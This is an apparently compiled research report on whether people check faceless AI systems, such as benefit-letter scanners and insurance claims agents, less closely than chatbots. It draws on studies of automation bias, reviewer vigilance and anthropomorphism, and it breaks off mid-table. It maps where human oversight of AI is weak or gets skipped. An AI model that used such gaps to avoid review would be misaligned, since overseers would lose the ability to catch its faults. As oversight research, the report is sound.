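# Whether overseers scrutinize AI systems without a human-like interface less than they scrutinize chatbots

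## What is being compared and how scrutiny can be measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The AI systems most people know are chatbots, which anyone can open and question. Many others have no chat interface. They rank posts in a feed, score loan applicants, sort mail or run jobs on a company's servers, and the people affected may not know that AI was used. Whether these systems get less oversight than chatbots depends on how often people check them and how critically they do so.

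In insurance, the same family of models can both answer employees' questions in a chat window and process claims. The German insurer Allianz is working with the AI company Anthropic to bring Anthropic's Claude models to an internal platform open to every employee. The two companies are also developing agents (software that carries out a task over many steps by itself) to handle paperwork and claims in motor and health insurance. Suppose the same model misreads the same exclusion clause in both settings. In the chat window, an employee reads the wrong answer seconds later, perhaps with the policy open alongside, and can ask a follow-up question. In claims processing, the error is recorded in a file and then affects how much is paid, and it is less clear who would notice it.

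How closely a person can scrutinize an AI system depends on what reaches them. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. It uses seven agents. A planner starts the process, a cyber agent protects data security, and three others check the policy coverage, the weather records and signs of fraud. A payout agent then calculates the amount, and an audit agent writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay each claim. If the weather agent matches a claim to the wrong storm, the professional will catch the error only if the summary reveals it or they check the underlying data. The claimant sees only a payment or a refusal, and may complain about getting too little but has no reason to report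 getting too much.

### Faceless and conversational systems

A conversational system is an AI system that people use by exchanging messages or speech with it. A faceless system affects people or processes without conversing or presenting itself as a person. The distinction depends on the interface, whatever the underlying technology. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a clear example of a faceless system that uses a language model. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record from November 2025, describes two tools that read about 25,000 scanned letters a day. One flags writers who may be at risk, for instance of suicide or domestic abuse. The other labels the remaining letters by topic, such as a change of address. Neither the public nor DWP staff interact with the tools; staff receive a label or a daily list of flagged cases. DWP entered "N/A"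 under appeals, saying that the output does not affect anyone's benefit. The Independent has relayed reports that DWP does not tell claimants about the tool.

Most systems fall somewhere between Whitemail and a chatbot, because designers can replace the interface and keep the AI. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, model the AI, the interface and the user as three separate blocks, using a video feed and a chatbot as examples. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) notes that natural-language interfaces can make existing bureaucratic systems easier for citizens to use, and *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a dashboard with a chat window for detecting attacks on drones. A film recommender with a chat window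 would be conversational in a limited way. The user could ask for something short and funny and object to the three titles it suggested, but would not see the ranking that excluded thousands of others.

Coding agents don't fit neatly into either category, since they take instructions in a chat and then do most of their work unseen. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared similar requests across its products. When the output was a blog post or article, the median conversation in its chat and Cowork products ran to 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Claude Code also worked with more autonomy than the chat products when both ran the same model, so the product probably matters more than the model.

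Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) indicates how long the agent works alone. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. The most experienced users had every action approved automatically in more than 40% of their sessions.

Systems differ in how much of what they do passes through an exchange with a person. When a chatbot answers a question, the exchange contains nearly everything that matters to the user. With a coding agent, it may contain only the request and a closing report, and nothing Whitemail does passes through such an exchange.

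### Who can check, and what they see

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. Operators check single outputs as they appear, developers watch aggregate behaviour over days or weeks, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. The paper's definition covers only people assigned to the job by an organization. That is too narrow for comparing chatbots with back-office software, because unassigned people such as journalists and claimants also get faults corrected. In this report, an overseer is therefore anyone with the standing to check an AI system and have it corrected.

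| Overseer | What they can see of a chatbot | What they can see of a faceless system |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Replies, with the questions that led to them | A label, score or summary, often without the input behind it |
| Deployer | Transcripts, ratings, complaints | Totals, error logs, cases that staff send back |
| Developer | Conversations on its own product, within privacy limits | Test results and technical logs, but little of what customers build around the model |
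| Auditor | Answers to test questions of the auditor's choosing | Whatever data and access the deployer grants |
| Regulator | The public product, plus complaints | Documents that it has the power to demand |
| Journalist | Their own trials and readers' screenshots | Official records, leaks, court papers, people's accounts |
| Affected person | Usually the reply itself | A refusal, a price, a delay, or no visible sign at all |

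Even insiders see only part of how an AI system is used and checked. When customers' software sends requests to Anthropic's models, Anthropic cannot reliably group those requests into sessions or observe whether the customers' staff review the results. Whitemail's developers tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, then reviewed its output by hand every day during a controlled live run.

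The routine that DWP describes for the vulnerability scanner has a less obvious gap. An analytics team assesses the daily list of people the tool flagged, so the team sees its false alarms. If the tool fails to flag a letter from someone in danger, that letter is not on the list. A caseworker may well read it while handling a claim, but not as a check on the scanner.

### Coverage, vigilance and response

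Scrutiny can fail because nobody looked, because somebody looked and saw nothing wrong, or because somebody saw the fault and could not get it fixed. Multiplying the corresponding chances gives a simple measure:

chance that someone catches and corrects a fault = coverage × vigilance × chance of response

Coverage is the share of a system's outputs or actions that an overseer looks at. Vigilance is the chance that an overseer who looks at a faulty output recognizes the fault. The chance of response is the chance that recognizing the fault leads to a correction.

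Research on what makes an overseer effective addresses vigilance and response more than coverage. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk, control over one's own conduct (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. The first affects response, and the other three affect vigilance. None ensures coverage, since an overseer could meet all four and still see only one output in a thousand. Response also depends on timing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a human "in the loop" who arrives after the consequential change is not a meaningful control.

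An example with invented figures shows why the factors need separating:

- back-office system: 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.006
- chatbot: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

Each look at the back-office system is twice as likely to expose a fault, but overseers look one tenth as often, so they catch and correct its faults one fifth as often. Perfect vigilance would raise the back-office figure only to 0.01. Raising coverage from 2% to 10% would close the gap, even if no one checked more carefully.

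The difference matters more when a fault repeats, as software faults tend to. If each faulty output had the same independent chance of correction, the first correction would come on average at the 167th faulty output in the back office (1 divided by 0.006) and at the 33rd for the chatbot (1 divided by 0.03). A system that produced 250 faulty outputs a day would reach the 167th within a day, while one that produced two a week would take more than a year and a half. This wait contributes to the detection lag, the time between the start of a harm and its recognition by someone able to stop it. Real lags are probably longer than this calculation suggests, because a reviewer who misses a fault once will often miss it again.

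The formula works with average coverage only if reviewers are equally likely to look at sound and faulty outputs, and they seldom are. In the Whitemail case they look at flagged letters, so coverage is high for false alarms and much lower for missed cases. A good alarm would instead direct reviewers to faulty outputs, so a team that looks at 2% of outputs could find far more than 2% of the faults. Vigilance can also mislead when measured alone, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score a perfect 1. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which counts false alarms as well as misses. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means that an overseer follows the AI when it is right and keeps their own judgment when it is wrong.

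The formula leaves out prevention. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) monitored their software agents little in real time and reviewed the work afterwards, but they also set limits and planned with the agent before it started. This early oversight reduces the number of faults to catch.

### Measuring how critically people check

People's own reports are a poor guide to how vigilant they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they resolved the fault). In the study, 36 participants each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the checks in two. Participants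 readily identified the failures that the checks exposed, but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not resolve, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative than confidence, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

In the formula's terms, coverage in this experiment was complete by design, because every output went to a participant who could correct it. The 39% success rate therefore estimates vigilance and response together. The participants used a conversational tool and knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

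Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what the automation did not flag, despite contrary evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so it can lower coverage, whereas automation bias lowers vigilance. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities such as intention or feeling to a machine. A review by Ibrahim and colleagues found that human-like cues can foster trust, which gives some reason to expect that people check chatbots less carefully,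 though experiments are needed to determine how large the effect is.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

The number of known failures depends on a system's exposure (the number of people, decisions or interactions through which it could do harm) as well as on scrutiny, so comparing failure counts can't by itself show whether chatbots are scrutinized more than systems without a human-like interface. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot and a back-office system each err in 1% of cases and that their overseers each catch 1% of the errors. If the chatbot holds 10 million conversations and the back-office system makes 100,000 decisions, the public record will contain 1,000 chatbot failures and 10 back-office failures. Scrutiny per fault is identical, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from exposure.

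The stakes also differ between systems, so low coverage is not in itself neglect. A light check may be sensible for a claim for spoiled food but not for a scanner that looks for signs of suicide. Novelty matters too, because a product that launched last month attracts testers and reporters who have no interest in a scoring tool that has run for ten years. Part of any gap in scrutiny between chatbots and older software may therefore reflect how new chatbots are, and it could fade as they age.

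Public access may matter more than any of these. Anyone can question a public chatbot and show the answer to a newspaper, but nobody outside DWP can send Whitemail a test letter and see which label it gets. Public access is closely related to having a conversational interface, but a system can have one without the other. A company's internal chatbot is closed to outsiders, and a public feed is open to anyone with an account.

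Faults also differ in how easy they are to prove. An invented citation in a chat reply takes a minute to look up. Showing that a risk score is unfair to some group usually requires many people's scores and outcomes. Even with one interface and one group of participants, Dissanayake and colleagues found that the share of silent defects resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Differences that large between faults could easily hide a difference between interfaces.

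The best way to isolate the interface's effect is to hold the AI fixed and change only the interface, as an experiment can. Anthropic's comparison of its chat products with Claude Code comes close for one model, but users choose the product themselves and may bring different work to it. Approval logs, review rates and audit records are mostly evidence about coverage. Laws also bear on coverage because they set who must look and how often, though a legal duty to look does not prove that anybody did. Appeals, recalls and enforcement cases bear on response. Incident records mix coverage, vigilance and response, and incident databases have selection biases. The best evidence on vigilance comes from experiments with planted faults, where the researchers know what there was to find. These experiments cannot measure coverage, because the experimenter has made sure that somebody looks.

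## How closely operators check automation that only displays results

An alarm, a risk score or a dashboard gives its operator a result but no way to question it. To check it, the operator has to look at something else, such as the gauge or scan it was based on. Psychologists have run experiments for decades on how well people check such results, first in simulated cockpits and later with doctors. They plant faults that a careful person could find and count how many people find them.

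### Errors of omission and commission

Operators make two kinds of mistake with such displays. They make an omission error when they miss a problem that the automation also failed to report. They make a commission error when they follow the automation's wrong advice despite other information that contradicts it. At DWP, someone who assumed that an unflagged letter held nothing urgent would risk an omission error, and someone who accepted a wrong topic label without reading the letter would make a commission error.

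Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick counted both kinds in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a final report to the US space agency NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

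Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (a 59% success rate), while the students without an aid missed 0.18 (97%). The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. It gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, about two fewer on the events the aid failed to announce, and about four fewer on those where the aid gave wrong instructions, for a net gain of five. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as grounds for alarm about cockpit design. That is fair if the aid tends to fail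 on the events that matter most, but if all events matter equally, the students were better off with it.

Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the misses very well, because the students believed that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who thought it failed more often did make fewer errors, but those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more. These correlations among 39 people suggest that operators can check less without thinking the machine infallible, as long as they think that watching is the machine's job.

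In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether adding a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs did no better than the individuals. Neither an instruction to verify every message nor the word "Verify" on the screen reduced omission errors. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives the operator something to check, while nothing on the screen prompts a check when the aid misses an event.

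### Attention and the loss of situation awareness

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an experiment on when people stop monitoring automation. Participants in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while automation checked for system malfunctions and missed some. The automation's reliability stayed constant for one group and varied over time for another. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

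People can watch a display well, then, when they have nothing else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review centres on this point and treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. People with several tasks shift attention away from the one that automation seems to be handling, and they keep doing so because it usually causes no harm. An operator may also look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows, or notice that it contradicts the automation and dismiss it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise distinguishes people who overlook signs of an error from people who regard the automation's judgement as better than their own. Making operators check the display more often would help only when they miss an error because they aren't looking.

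A visible failure can restore operators' attention, though perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when designers automate most of a job and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators lose the skill they need for takeovers because they no longer practise the job. Takeovers are also the hard cases, so operators of automated plants need more training than before. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a system because it makes better decisions than its staff, the staff are poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right. For example,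 a loan officer who could not have calculated a credit score can judge only whether it looks plausible.

An operator who only monitors an automated system gradually loses situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, what that implies and what is likely to happen next. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system that failed. People who had relied on the automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide what to do after the failure, because they had been receiving answers instead of working them out. The loss was smaller when they had kept more control.

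Automation can also hide the evidence of a problem. In a 1985 accident on a China Airlines flight, one engine lost power and the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, which concealed the power loss from the crew. When the crew disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived steeply. In Allianz's Project Nemo, a summary could similarly hide a wrongly matched storm, even from a professional who read every summary.

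### Rare faults

Good automation makes the remaining faults harder to catch. When targets are rare, people say "nothing there" more often and miss more of the targets that do appear. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studies it with people who sort images of white blood cells into blasts (a rare, immature type) and others. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who passes everything is right 99% of the time, so the habit is easy to acquire. Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. According to the same paper, people who see the same low rate of targets tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion adds little.

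*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that verifying a highly accurate AI system can take more effort than verifying a poor one. The more accurate system can still be safer at a given volume. Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so that 2% of outputs contain errors that get through. If the error rate falls to 1% and reviewers catch only 30% of the errors, that share drops to 0.7%.

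Total errors can rise even when the error rate falls, if volume grows enough. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that makes half as many errors per application but receives three times as many applications, so it approves 50% more harmful ones than before.

### Professionals who work with AI scores and flags

The cockpit experiments used students and simple automation. In recent experiments, many medical professionals accepted wrong answers even though they had the knowledge to reject them.

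The largest drops come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer risk. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment, in which nine readers judged 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks labeled harmless features as suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall).

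| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right and then a wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, without AI and then with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The mammography figures exaggerate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with right advice, and readers probably perform better with right advice than with none. The aneurysm experiment has a fairer baseline but only 30 readings in each cell. Experience protected readers completely in one study and partly in the other. The type of output may matter, because an expert can inspect the spot where a false mark appears on an artery, whereas a suggested rating sums up the whole image without showing where to look.

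People who know that an AI is unreliable may still follow its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, did so even after the researchers told them that the system was unreliable. Skitka's students had received a similar warning.

These experiments contain many planted errors, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI model that made its own mistakes. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate on screen. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of the aided assessments, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. An answer counted as right if it fell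 on the correct side of the 25% threshold for a type of DNA test. Because the 7% is a share of all aided assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, the rate must have been higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right.

Time pressure made the errors from these reversals larger but did not make the reversals more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. This is another reason to distrust an overseer's confidence as a measure of vigilance.

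Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested hiding the scores that are likely to be wrong as a safeguard. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. One group saw every score. For the other group, the model withheld its wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

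| Decisions where the AI's score was wrong or withheld | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (share of patients who did not need them) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (share of patients who needed them) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level but left missed treatment as high as before. Some clinicians apparently took a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although each had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld score was not evidence either way. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference for significance. The cases without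 AI always came first, so tiredness may account for part of the effects. Still, when a system flags only some cases, people may give the unflagged ones less attention than they would with no system at all.

Public administration has many systems of this kind. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the main US food-assistance programme, assuming that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect. If reviewers look only at flagged cases and correct 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions reach the target. Perfect correction raises that to 21. Adding ordinary review, which can reach unflagged cases, raises it to 24 even at the 60% correction rate, so in this model wider coverage helps more than perfect correction of flagged cases. The result depends on the assumed rates, and the simulation includes no observations of officials doing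 this work. Real officials might also check unflagged cases less carefully, as the clinicians apparently did.

### When checking less is rational

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. An operator with several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, and so will miss some faults even with the best possible timing of glances. To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher has to work out how often a well-informed person would look and then show that the operator looked less often.

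The simplest version of the calculation says that checking an output pays when

probability of a fault × loss from the fault > cost of a check

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of decisions on small insurance claims are wrong, each wrong decision costs $200 and each check costs $3. The insurer would spend $3 per check to avoid an expected loss of $2, so it should let the claims through unchecked. If a wrong decision costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200 per claim and the insurer should check every one.

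This version assumes that a check always finds the fault and leads to a correction. If reviewers recognize only half of the faults, the left-hand side halves. Poor vigilance therefore makes it rational to check less, and a company could cite its reviewers' weak record as a reason to stop reviewing. Checks also vary in how much effort they take. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models verification as varying in depth, where early effort finds the obvious errors and later effort may mean redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. It also includes the effort of redoing the work once somebody finds an error.

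*Counting the Bandages* (2026) takes up the question of how long to check. The logic is easiest to follow if each extra minute has the same chance of exposing an error that is still there. Write q for the system's error rate, τ for the average time it takes to find an error, w for the cost of a minute and L for the loss from an error that escapes. A check of t minutes then has an expected cost of

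wt + qLe^(−t/τ)

The first term is the reviewer's time and the second is the expected loss from errors that get through. The cost is lowest at

t* = τ ln(q/q†), where q† = wτ/L

When the error rate is below the threshold q†, the best checking time is zero.

Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average and that an escaped error does as much harm as losing 5,000 minutes of work. The threshold q† is then 0.1%. With an error rate of 4%, the best check lasts about 18 minutes. If a better model lowers the error rate to 1%, the best check lasts about 11.5 minutes. In both cases, 0.1% of outputs are faulty and escape. The better model saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce escaped errors, even though the reviewer isn't complacent.

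In the same model, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 4% checks for 11.5 minutes and lets through four times as many errors as they should. After subtracting the time saved, the net loss is equivalent to about eight minutes of work per output. Believing the rate is 4% when it is really 1% leads to a loss of about three minutes, so when the error rate is uncertain, it is better to check somewhat too much than too little. *Counting the Bandages* tests its predictions about checking time and over-trust on AI reviewers, so it is unclear how closely human reviewers follow them, though the paper cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes.

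An operator who has never checked normally doesn't know the fault rate, and so can't do this calculation. As *Counting the Bandages* puts it, "Autonomy is earned by checking." In the $200 example, skipping checks is justified only if fewer than 1.5% of decisions are wrong. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if n random checks find no faults, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so the insurer would need about 200 clean checks before it could stop. It would have to restart the count after any change to the model or to the kind of claims coming in. It couldn't rely on a lack of complaints instead, because overpaid customers seldom complain.

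A check is also worth much more than the simple rule implies when a fault repeats. If one software error affects 1,000 claims, finding it in the first claim prevents the loss on the other 999 as well. The person who decides whether to check may not be the one who bears the loss. A caseworker with a queue to clear loses time on each check, while the claimant is harmed by any error that gets through. Checking few claims can then be rational for the caseworker but far too little for everyone affected. Employers can try to correct this with pay, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

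Skitka's first experiment is suggestive but not conclusive by Moray and Inagaki's standard, because it recorded whether students responded to events, not how often they looked at the gauges. Without that record, their monitoring can't be compared with an ideal schedule. But if the aided students had neglected the gauges to do something more valuable, their joystick tracking should have improved. It did not improve significantly, and they reported as much effort as the students without the aid, so they seem to have gained little by missing events.

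### The missing comparison with chatbots

Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant with varying reliability. The medical experiments compared wrong advice with right advice or no advice. These studies are good evidence that people under-check automation that only displays results, at least when they are busy or inexperienced. None of them gave another group the same advice through a chat window, so they don't show whether the same people would check a chatbot more closely. The answer is hard to guess. A chatbot lets a doubtful user ask for reasons, but *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

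## What conversation and human-like cues do to checking

Several researchers have given people the same advice or text through a chatbot and through a display to test which they check more closely. When the content included errors, people accepted them more readily from a fluent chatbot than from a dashboard or a static page, though not in every experiment and usually by a modest margin. The evidence on human-like names, voices and descriptions is weaker, because most of those experiments asked people how much they trusted a machine and did not record whether they caught its mistakes.

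### Why conversation might change checking

People bring habits from human conversation to computers. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) summarizes early experiments in which people confided in computers that had "confided" in them, treated computers as members of their own group or another, and applied social stereotypes to them. In conversation, people also assume that a speaker is trying to tell the truth, which the philosopher Paul Grice counted among the rules that make conversation work. A user who extends this assumption to a chatbot believes what it says unless they have a reason to doubt it.

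People may read more understanding into a program than its workings justify, even when they know it is a machine. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare it to seeing faces in clouds, because coherent, responsive text gives the impression of a mind behind it. They also distinguish agency (such as planning and self-control) from experience (such as feeling pain). Users who attribute agency to a chatbot have an obvious reason to check it less. Attributing experience gives them less reason, since they can find a chatbot warm without thinking it good at arithmetic. Perceived competence does seem to matter, since in work by Kim and colleagues that *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes, people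 put more trust in robots that were more human-like because they thought them more intelligent.

A chatbot also turns evidence into a story. For a suspected network attack, a dashboard might show packet counts, sensor readings and a chart of which readings mattered most, whereas a chatbot might write two smooth sentences that name the attack and give the reason. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* argues that the story makes uncertainty harder to notice unless the interface displays it, while raw readings encourage people to inspect the data. (Explainable AI, or XAI, is a set of methods for showing why a model gave a particular answer.) *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) points to the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's belief that they understand something better than they do. Someone who has read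 a plausible explanation may feel that they have already checked the system's answer.

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask what would have changed it, and can object to the reply. He et al. expected this to make people rely on AI more appropriately, and designed an experiment to test this.

### Human-like robots, voices and descriptions

In 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator and gave some of them a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) notes in its review of this work that people trusted the car more when it had human-like features. Ewart de Visser and colleagues (2016) gave participants advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like. This finding matters more for oversight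 than the driving result, because an overseer should trust a system less as its mistakes accumulate.

Most later robot studies also found that people trusted human-like machines more. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 78 studies, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch found that human-like design had a medium positive effect overall on how people perceived and responded to robots, but they found no benefit for task performance.

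Some of the link between human-likeness and trust may not come from design. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment on a decision aid with three cues, each either human-like or machine-like. Human-like communication made the aid seem slightly more human (average rating 4.00 against 3.71), but no combination of cues directly changed trust. People who saw the aid as more human did trust it more, and the paper concludes that the cues work indirectly, by changing how human the aid seems. But people inclined to trust machines may also be inclined to see them as human, in which case removing the cues would not make anyone check more.

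The same doubt applies to *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), which surveyed 173 Americans. People who used both ChatGPT and Google every day rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.47 among people who used only Google daily. They also saw ChatGPT as more human-like (3.97 against 3.03) and were more willing to prefer it for that reason even if its information was incorrect or misleading (3.52 against 2.72). Heavy use might increase trust, or trusting people might become heavy users, but either way the people who read the most chatbot answers may be the least bothered by errors.

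*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) found that, overall, people were no more likely to trust an AI product when its description used human-like language. In the experiment, 954 people chose between pairs of fictional AI products, such as two health apps or two tutors. One description in each pair used human-like language, such as verbs for knowing or deciding, and the other avoided it. Some wording may have affected trust in some products. In the first of the two studies, 64% of the people who chose a product called IntelliTrade had read its human-like description, compared with 50% in an even split.

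Human-likeness can also go with less trust. In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), people attributed more of a mind to a chatbot when its task was human-like rather than computer-like, yet trusted it less. Perhaps people doubt that machines can do human jobs well. Hüholt varied the task and not the interface, so the result doesn't show that a chat window makes people suspicious. Díaz and colleagues note that human-like design can also backfire by suggesting abilities a system lacks, which leads to disappointment when people use it.

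### Measuring resistance to wrong advice

Trust ratings don't show whether anyone caught an error. To measure that, an experimenter needs to know what a person thought before seeing the AI's advice. Participants therefore decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. The informative cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. Researchers calculate two scores from these cases:

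- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong

Suppose that someone makes 20 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 14 times. The figures are invented.

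| First judgment | AI's advice | Cases | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

RAIR is 3/6, or 0.50, and RSR is 1/4, or 0.25. The person had 12 right answers both before and after the advice, because they corrected three mistakes and gave up three right answers. Accuracy alone would therefore not show that the advice had any effect.

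Measuring appropriate reliance requires both scores. A person who always ignored the AI would have a perfect RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and a person who always obeyed it would have the reverse. RSR approximates vigilance, since keeping a right answer means resisting a faulty output, but it leaves out cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. It also depends on the person having formed a judgment first. People often open a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and an official who receives only a risk score may never work out their own. Real vigilance may therefore be lower than RSR suggests for both kinds of system.

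### The loan experiment

He and colleagues asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. Each person judged ten applicants, first alone and then with a verdict from an AI that was 70% accurate. One group saw only the verdict, while the others could also explore five kinds of explanation for it, such as a chart of the facts that weighed most or the smallest change that would reverse the verdict.

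The dashboard group found these explanations under tabs. Another group used a chatbot with a menu of questions to click. A third group also used a menu chatbot, but theirs directed them back to the three facts they had named as most important in their first decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, which ran the same explanation tools and wrote up the results.

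| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Menu chatbot | Steering chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
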